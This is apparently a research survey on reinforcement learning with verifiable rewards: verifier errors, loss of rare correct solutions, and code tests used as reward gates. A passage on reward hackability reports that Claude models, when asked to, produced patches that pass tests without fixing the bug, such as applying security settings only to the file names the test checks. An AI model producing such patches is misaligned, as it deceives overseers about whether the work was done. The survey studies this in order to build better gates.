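| Policy | Checker alone | Rewarding successful appeals | Correcting with ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
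| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rewarding successful appeals lowered accuracy for three of the four policies, which seems to conflict with the gains in *TinyV* from the same judge. The training data probably explains the difference. These runs used DeepScaleR, where most answers are simple, so the judge had fewer false rejections to overturn and a larger share of its approvals were probably mistakes.

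It is less clear that the correction works by repairing the checker's errors. Each weight equals the ordinary reward minus (1 − ρ). In the basic form of policy-gradient training, subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, so the weights add no information about which answers were correct. In practice, the weights replace GRPO's comparison within each group, so even a group with no accepted answers affects the policy. The results also changed very little when the researchers deliberately set ρ between 10 and 30 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which fits this pattern.

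The weights also show why a single ρ cannot restore the balance between conventional and unusual answers. For a kind of correct answer with its own rejection rate ρ_c, the average weight works out as

ρ − ρ_c

In the earlier example, the gate rejected 5 per cent of conventional correct answers and 60 per cent of unusual ones, or 7.75 per cent of correct answers overall. The average weights are +0.03 for conventional correct answers, −0.52 for unusual correct ones and −0.92 for wrong ones. Training still pushes down unusual correct answers more than half as hard as wrong ones.

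The correction can nevertheless raise accuracy when rejection rates differ between formats. In one test, the verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Without the correction, training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent and its pass@8 from 39.7 to 35.4 per cent. With it, accuracy rose to 31.9 per cent and pass@8 to 43.6 per cent. (These figures come from the paper itself and differ slightly from those quoted earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey.) The scores do not show whether the policy kept using the formats that the verifier often rejected, since dropping them could also have raised accuracy.

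Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes. The correction failed even with the exact error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped. It failed because the checker consistently rejects the right answer and rewards a wrong one on the questions with wrong keys, and an average over all questions doesn't show this.

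## Rare solutions lost even when the verifier is right

A policy can lose rare correct solutions even when the verifier is always right. It is trained only on the answers it samples, and updates on other answers may make a rare correct answer even less likely before it is ever sampled.

### How often training sees a rare answer

Suppose a correct method has a probability of 0.001. It appears in about one in 125 groups of eight. The table gives the chance that a method appears at least once if the policy does not change. Twenty groups correspond to 20 passes through the training problems.

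| Probability of the method | One group of eight | Twenty groups of eight | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 99.97% | almost 100% |

If a model has a 1% chance of using a method on each attempt, a user who can check 256 attempts will usually find it, but a single training group usually won't contain it.

A group that contains only wrong answers provides no learning signal in GRPO, so it does not make the rare method less likely. But all prompts share the same weights, so updates from other problems can still lower the method's probability. A common correct method for the same problem can lower it further, because most groups contain the common method and training keeps reinforcing it.

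### Solved problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared ProRL and several other trained models with their starting models, giving each the same number of attempts per question. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model didn't, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
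| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the two largest lost only about 1 per cent of the questions they could solve before training. Some of these changes are luck, since a model may solve a very hard question in one test and miss it in the next. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally common on average. Chance could easily produce 23 losses and 16 gains, but not plausibly the 175 losses and 48 gains seen with ProRL.

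The losses grew during training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent.

They also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, using the same starting model and problems for both. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, DAPO scored 40.8 per cent with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 66.9 per cent, the starting model 63.2 and DAPO 55.2. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the policy sampling a solution, so the result fits the idea that sampling causes much of the loss. But the given solutions also contain information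 that a pass-or-fail reward lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

### Committing before the rare answer appears

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses the name *pass@k inversion* for a rise in accuracy that comes with a fall in pass@k at large k. Zhou explains it with a model of a single problem that has two kinds of answer. The starting policy gives a correct answer with probability w and a wrong one with probability 1 − w. Training eventually commits the policy to one kind, the correct one if w is at least some threshold τ and the wrong one if it is lower. Pass@k for that problem then changes by

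+(1 − w)^k if w ≥ τ

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] if w < τ

For example, two problems might have w = 0.3 and w = 0.01, with a threshold between them. Before training, average accuracy is 15.5 per cent and average pass@256 is 96 per cent. After training, the policy always solves the first problem and never the second, so average accuracy rises to 50 per cent while average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

The formula applies if the policy commits in this way, but Zhou does not claim that GRPO must make it do so. The exact best policy under a KL penalty would make any correct answer, however rare, more likely when competing answers are wrong. Zhou therefore attributes the loss to finite sampling, with the policy becoming more concentrated before it has sampled enough rare successes.

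If this account is right, losses should fall mainly on "boundary" problems, which the starting model solves less than 10 per cent of the time but has more than a 40 per cent chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems three times. GRPO raised accuracy from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent. On boundary problems, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

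Zhou then tried to protect those problems with a method that draws eight answers to each training problem from the starting model and applies GRPO only if at least one is correct. Otherwise it applies a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model on that problem. Accuracy rose to 29.0 per cent and pass@256 to 73.0, and the loss on boundary problems disappeared. Applying a KL penalty uniformly to every problem preserved rare solutions less well, still losing 18 points on boundary problems in a single run.

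The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall, and does not explain the difference. A 39-point fall on boundary problems is also hard to reconcile with an overall fall of less than one point, unless there were very few boundary problems or large gains on other problems offset the fall.

### The missing first step

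A model might lose a solution because it no longer starts on it or because it can no longer finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates the two causes using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution and check any answer exactly, so the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

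The study covers two training runs on 3-billion-parameter models, one with GRPO and the other with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a separate network. The last column gives the average share of a problem's valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts.

| Run and checkpoint | Accuracy | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, starting model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
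| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, the model first learned to solve more problems, partly by learning the answer format, and then lost some of that range. The final model still solved more problems than the starting model, so it had mostly lost solutions gained earlier in training. It also found fewer of the valid solutions to problems it could still solve. On the 58 problems that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent.

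Zhou and Li then took 1,530 valid solutions written by a program and measured how the PPO model's probability for each token changed between steps 25 and 275. The log probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token up to the first arithmetic operation and 0.28 per token afterwards, so on average each early token became about 90 times less likely and each later token about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, which correspond to factors of about 3,200 and 2.

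They also gave the model an opening, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. At step 275, the PPO model completed a valid solution with the chosen opening 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent without this help. Any model would benefit from being given the first step, but the step 50 model succeeded only 11.3 per cent of the time with the same help. The model had therefore become better at finishing these solutions, even though it had mostly stopped starting them. There were also 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of those openings at step 275, it succeeded 52.9 per cent of the time, about as often as before.

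Countdown solutions are so short that they leave little room for mistakes after the first step. In longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found that these mistakes become a second obstacle, but they still saw the narrowing at the start. One school problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's total. Qwen2.5-7B solved it both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, it worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After training, it never did so in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers used the same algebraic equation.

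### When unsolvable problems become solvable

A model can learn to solve new problems during RLVR even as it loses the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems with no KL penalty. On three other benchmarks, the starting model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. The trained model solved 134 of these at one or more of six checkpoints. By the end, it still solved only 38 of them, and it had lost 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

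The figure of 134 is probably too high, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 78 per cent chance of solving it at least once in six new sets of 256, even if the model never changes. The evidence for lasting losses is stronger than the evidence for lasting gains. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct answers before training, while only 3 of the 38 final gains had that many at the end. If an unchanged model gives five correct answers to a problem over two equal tests, there is only a 3 per cent chance that all five fall in the first test.

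A second experiment gives stronger evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves. The researchers updated the policy only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while updating only on problems the policy already solved more often tended to lower pass@256.

The paper explains this as *overtraining*. A small rise in the probability P of a correct answer increases pass@k in proportion to

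k(1 − P)^(k − 1)

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to P, the policy's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 256 when P = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when P = 1/8. Once the policy solves a problem one time in eight, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions. By the end of training, the policy got at least seven of eight answers right on 64 per cent of the training problems, up from 16 per cent. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

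The argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight does not prove that P is near 1/8. A very rare solution sometimes turns up by luck, and reinforcing that first success can make the policy produce it reliably.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to *primacy bias*, in which a model relies too heavily on what it learned early, in this case before reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common in the data than others, and then applied GRPO. Pass@k fell during GRPO, but it did not fall when they applied GRPO to a network with random weights.

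In one study of language models, reinforcement learning changed the network's internal features very little. A linear approximation around the starting weights closely predicted the trained model's outputs, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13, compared with more than 12 for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly uses features the model already has, which may not be enough for hard problems. It does not show that small changes cause the loss of solutions.

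Their test on mathematics is more direct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on easy, hard or all problems for 512 steps and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss but barely raised accuracy on those problems. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. But it also stopped solving some easier ones, and overall pass@128 fell.

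### Reconciling the results

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because a fall in pass@k can hide real gains. In the overtraining experiment, the starting model could solve 73 per cent of the problems. After training, the model could no longer solve 21 per cent of these, but it could solve 14 per cent of the rest, which was a much smaller group. At the same two rates, pass@256 would have risen on any benchmark where the starting model could solve fewer than 40 per cent of the problems.

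The rates will differ between subjects, but the arithmetic fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation for the conflict. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has few solutions to forget, so its gains show up in the total. On mathematics, where models have already had a lot of training, the losses outweigh the gains. The results for ProRL's second version do not clearly support this explanation. It gained 39 questions outside mathematics and only 9 in mathematics, but it also lost 113 outside mathematics, so the losses outweighed the gains there too.

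The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Wu and colleagues saw net gains on two benchmarks at intermediate checkpoints, but net losses by the end. Zhou and Li's PPO model looks narrower than it was at step 50 but broader than its starting model. Comparing only the first and last models misses the rise and fall in between.

The two explanations are still in tension. The overtraining explanation attributes the loss of rare solutions to repeated updates on problems the policy already solves, but the longer hard-only run shows that a policy can forget those problems if it is never trained on them. A sensible training mix probably needs some easier problems, but far fewer than a policy sees when it keeps training on the full set.

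A different training history can also avoid the narrowing. Zhou and Li examined OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. From the first stage to the last, its accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@64 from 78.1 to 82.8, while the entropy of its first calculation barely fell, from 1.19 to 1.14. In a Qwen model of the same size that went straight to RLVR, that entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 and pass@64 hardly changed. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which stage made the difference, but RLVR does not always reduce variety.

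### Training on problems the policy has not solved

The overtraining paper's remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much pass@k is likely to improve with more training on it. With eight answers per problem, BBG gives a weight of 6.0 to a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 to one with a single correct answer and 0.2 to one with three, and it skips problems with four or more. The baseline in the comparison below is a basic form of policy-gradient training that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones.

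| Pass@256 | Starting model | Basic training | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG mostly preserved what the starting model could do. The one large improvement, on AIME 2025, amounts to three more problems out of 30, and each method had only one run. BBG was slightly less accurate on a single attempt, scoring 37.1 per cent on OlympiadBench against 39.6 for GRPO. Stopping training early is simpler and recovers part of the loss in pass@256. With a related method, stopping after five passes instead of twenty raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9 to 79.4 per cent.

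GRPO ignores groups with no correct answers, but BBG gives every answer in them a reward of −1. Training then makes all of these answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers that the policy has not yet tried. This works only if the rejections are right. When a checker wrongly rejects the one correct answer in a group, GRPO still ignores the group, but BBG makes that answer less likely and gives this update its highest weight.

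### Paying extra for unusual correct answers

Another remedy is to reward novelty among correct answers. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. They first used supervised fine-tuning on correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

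Their novelty bonus measures how surprising a correct answer is to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It averages the negative log probability of the answer's 100 least likely tokens, because most tokens in a long answer are predictable and would drown out the rare decisions. It then compares this score with those of the other correct answers to the same puzzle:

bonus = 0.1 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

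The researchers limit the fraction to between −2 and 2, so the bonus never exceeds 0.2. Wrong answers get no bonus, however unusual they are.

| Pass@32 | OlymMATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 23.0% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.0% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| With novelty bonus | 36.0% | 76.7% | 71.0% |

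Plain reinforcement learning raised pass@32 on the hard problems here, which is further evidence that training on a verifier's verdicts can extend what a model solves. But on OlymMATH-Hard, passages in which the model tried out a tentative idea fell from an average of 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and passages in which it abandoned a line of reasoning fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The novelty bonus restored much of the drop in tentative ideas and all of the drop in abandoned lines of reasoning.

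The gain from 29 to 36 per cent is promising but uncertain. Both models solved 20 of the 100 problems in OlymMATH-Hard, the novelty model alone solved another 16, and the plain model alone solved another 9. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those last 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would happen 23 per cent of the time. On the training puzzles, accuracy with the bonus rose from 53.5 to 66.7 per cent on one type but fell from 79.5 to 46.0 per cent on another. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one starting model and one family of algorithms.

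### Keeping several strategies alive

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe a more severe failure they call *strategy collapse*, in which accuracy itself drops suddenly late in training. They define a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities rise or fall together when the model is updated. In their tests, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods.

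They prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent collapse onto one strategy, because strategies succeed at different rates even when the verifier is perfect. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If training treats each strategy as a unit, their average rewards differ by 0.3, and at β = 0.01 the best policy multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by about 10¹³. If training could instead pick out the successful uses of each strategy, those odds would change only by a factor of 1.5. How far training shifts away from a less reliable strategy therefore depends on how well it can separate that strategy's successes from its failures.

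Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a strong language model writes four different solution strategies for each problem, and the policy produces some answers with each one as a starting hint. A penalty then discourages any strategy from growing faster than the others relative to the starting model. Because the penalty compares only relative growth, all the strategies can improve together.

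With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning averaged 56.7 per cent accuracy on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3 for the best of the other methods. The same hints without the penalty gave no improvement over 43.3. On MATH-500, Mesh Learning reached 86.8 per cent and the best standard method 84.3. Huang and colleagues also report that its advantage in pass@128 on AIME 2026 was 32.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gains there is uncertain, but Mesh Learning did better across several benchmarks and two model families.

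The hints matter because they make the policy start solutions it might not start by itself, which is the step Zhou and Li found to be missing. Asking a trained Countdown model for a different method only raised the share of valid solutions it found from 11.1 to 12.5 per cent. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into its later layers raised the share to 15.2 per cent without lowering accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on several solutions per puzzle had a much larger effect on the share found. The resulting model found 70.9 per cent of the valid solutions, compared with 26.8 per cent for the GRPO model, but its accuracy was lower, at 33.3 per cent compared with 42.9 per cent.

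### How much of the loss comes from rejecting by default

The Countdown models lost solutions under an exact checker, so this can happen without false rejections. It can also happen without a KL penalty, since the overtraining experiment did not use one. The checkers in the mathematics experiments do make mistakes, but none of these studies measured how many problems were lost because of them.

Pass-or-fail scoring causes some of the loss, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with no accepted answer. Partial credit does not fully prevent it. Maniparambil and colleagues gave credit for partly completed puzzle boards, and plain reinforcement learning still cut tentative ideas and backtracking on the training puzzles by at least 95 per cent. BBG and hard-only training kept a pass-or-fail check and avoided most or all of the loss by changing which problems the policy learned from. Most of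 the loss in these experiments therefore seems to come from small samples and too much training on solved problems, and more lenient scoring would not fix either.

A strict gate can still make the loss worse. Suppose the policy uses a method with probability 0.001 and the gate rejects half of the answers that use it. The policy then gets a reward for that method in one group in 250 instead of one in 125. When the gate wrongly rejects a group's only correct answer, it wastes a rare chance to reinforce the method, and the policy may not sample that method again before training ends.

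## Code tests and proof checkers as gates

The more correct solutions a strict gate rejects, the more it adds to the loss of rare ones. In programming, it is hard to write tests that reject few correct solutions, because a task usually has many valid solutions and the person writing the tests often has only one in mind.

### From tests to a reward

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Let s_k be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it doesn't. With K tests, the usual reward for code is

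reward = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A crash, a timeout or a missing function counts as a failed test, so a test suite is a fail-closed gate.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the numbers appearing more than once in a list. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, 1, the reference solution scans from left to right and returns 3, 1. Another solution sorts the list first and returns 1, 3. The task didn't specify an order, so both are correct, and a test that accepts only 3, 1 is too *narrow*. A test is also too narrow if it calls the function "find_duplicates" when the task never gave that name. Tests can also be too *loose*. If the only test uses the list 1, 1 and expects 1, a program that always returns the first number passes.

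Training then makes the sorting solution less likely, as it does any correct answer that a gate rejects while others in the group pass. In a group of five scanning programs and three sorting ones, the scanning programs get an advantage of +0.77 and the sorting ones −1.29. The policy could avoid the rejection by restoring the original order after sorting, but it isn't given the test, and the task doesn't require the extra step.

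### Tests that fit only the author's solution

The best-known audits are of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The hidden tests come from the original developer's fix, the *reference patch*, so they often match that fix more closely than they match the report.

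OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1 per cent of them because the tests might reject valid solutions. One test required a warning whose exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. The 61.1 per cent figure is probably too high, because three people reviewed each task and the most severe verdict counted. If they judged independently, each would have needed to flag only 27 per cent of tasks to produce it. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed the screening and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

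Narrow tests survived even there. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the task did not specify.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features that the description left out.
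- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the task description, so many valid patches fail before the tests start.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark if the other 362 are all sound. But a policy would be trained on the same concentration of flawed tasks, because they look like hard ones and a designer who selects hard problems to encourage exploration will pick up more than the usual share of them.

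Narrow tests can also favour a model that remembers the author's solution over one that works out its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

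OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some by narrow tests and others by loose ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state, such as a name, an order or an exact piece of text.

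An even larger group of 247 had faults in the grading software or its environment. Some test runs started as many as 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed before running any tests, which a fail-closed gate records as a wrong answer.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the remaining 642 tasks. The tests therefore accept at least one solution to nearly every task, but the score does not show that they accept unusual solutions.

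### Tests that accept wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how loose tests affect training. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per task. Five pairs of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 tasks. In each pair, one run used the original tests as its reward and the other used only the additional tests.

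Runs that used the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On held-out tasks, the two kinds of run ended only 0.20 points apart (90 per cent interval −0.42 to 0.74), and both improved on the starting model.

The loose tests probably did so little harm because the policy never learned to exploit them. About 15 per cent of rewarded programs failed the additional tests both early and late in training, and the starting model already made the same mistakes. A designer can look for tasks with loose tests before training by sampling programs from the starting model. With 16 samples per task, this predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

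The stricter tests were also sometimes wrong. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, an audit confirmed only 47.57 per cent as wrong. The rest included correct programs rejected by faulty tests and programs that failed on inputs the task did not allow. Replacing three tests with a hundred removed many false acceptances but added some false rejections, with little net effect on accuracy. Accuracy does not measure how varied the solutions were, and the runs lasted only 400 steps.

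Stronger models find more ways to exploit tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models for patches that pass the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference on 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent. One patch applied security settings only to the exact file names that appeared in the test. Some of the others may be valid alternatives, since different behaviour is not always wrong. The models also saw part of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see.

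Wrong patches also pass tests when no one has asked for wrong ones. Rajan checked 873 patches from an open coding model's training data that had all passed their tests, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong.

### Tests written to close the gaps

Adding tests written by a language model can make a suite reject correct solutions. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 tasks to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected it. Some used a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single faulty test can reject a correct solution. If a designer added five tests generated this way, and their faults were independent and occurred at the same rate, the suite would accept the reference patch less than 1 per cent of the time.

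Most of these faults are easy to catch by running each new test on the reference patch and discarding any test the patch fails. Rajan did this, then had a model judge whether the remaining tests blocked the exploits. Of the 42 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 26 were right. The other 16 tests accepted both the reference patch and the exploit, so they did no harm but added no protection.

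This check cannot detect narrow tests. Those in SWE-bench accept the reference patch because its author wrote them to fit it. Dan and colleagues used a better check when they revised a task's instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed. One solution is still a small sample. If a test rejects 20 per cent of valid solutions, one independent valid solution has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the problem, and five have a 67 per cent chance.

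### Partial credit

A designer can make the gate less strict by rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes. This makes reward much more plentiful on hard problems. When no program in a group passes every test, an all-or-nothing reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, but partial credit usually still ranks the programs.

Partial credit only sometimes protects a wrongly rejected program. Suppose the three sorting programs fail one narrow test out of 20 and so earn 0.95, while the five scanning programs earn 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks along with the gap, so the sorting programs still get an advantage of −1.29, the same as if they had earned 0. Partial credit helps if the group also contains plainly wrong programs. With four programs at 1, two sorting programs at 0.95 and two wrong ones at 0, the sorting programs get +0.50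 instead of the −1 they would get without partial credit. It doesn't help a program that lacks a required function name that was missing from the prompt, because every test that imports the name fails.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with all other settings equal. They trained three open models on programming problems for 768 steps, without a KL penalty, and tested them on 403 other problems. RLOO is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation.

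| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests required | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all tests required | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

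With GRPO, partial credit sped up early training for the DeepSeek model but did not improve its final results. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Two points is only about eight problems, but if the strict reward were suppressing exploration, pass@16 should have been higher with partial credit.

The likely reason is that passing more tests does not always bring a program closer to a correct one. On one problem, a brute-force program passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a better approach but had a bug and scored lower, so partial credit discouraged it and reinforced the brute-force one. Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which no sampled program passed every test. In 57.4 per cent of them, training would have reinforced at least one program with the wrong approach while discouraging one that needed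 only a small fix.

Their judge, however, classified programs as being on the wrong track if their core algorithm differed from the reference solution's. Some of those programs may have been early attempts at an unusual method that could have worked. The same category also included programs fitted to the visible pattern of the tests, for which the case for strictness is stronger. Partial credit rewards such a program for every test it passes, while the strict reward gives it nothing unless it passes them all.

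Partial credit matters more when the policy has no successes to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small programming language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria, where a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Sun and colleagues then trained it in three ways:

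- The strict reward alone led nowhere.
- Partial credit alone helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.
- Partial credit followed by the strict reward kept the success rate below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, after which it rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

The strict reward can work with a success rate well below 1 per cent, because each step sampled 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of the steps contain at least one full success, which GRPO strongly reinforces, compared with fewer than one step in a thousand at a success rate of one in a million. Partial credit seems to have raised the success rate from the lower range to the higher one, and training with the strict reward then raised it further.

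Starting with partial credit does not always help. On a harder family of puzzles, it never led to a full success. Li and colleagues also switched from partial credit to the strict reward, and their model reached 40.6 per cent at pass@1 and 57.8 per cent at pass@16, almost the same as with the strict reward throughout. The model could already solve many of its problems, so it had less need of a warm-up. Practice on easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only some puzzles work. Practice on a related pattern-matching family let the policy learn the target puzzles under a strict reward, while practice on a numerical family of similar difficulty did not.

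### Correctness first, then speed

Program optimisation combines a strict gate with a graded score. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. A program earned nothing unless it passed every test, in which case its reward was its speed relative to the compiler's version.

The share of programs that passed rose from 61.4 to 95.0 per cent, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46 times. That average counts each failed program as a speedup of 1, so part of the gain came from fewer failures. Among passing programs, the average rose from about 1.16 to 1.48. The gate evidently did not limit the policy to safe copies of the compiler's output.

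It does make copying attractive. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar reward for C++ programs and points out that a copy of the input program always passes and earns exactly 1. A rewrite that is s times as fast and passes with probability q earns q·s on average, so it beats copying only if

q > 1/s

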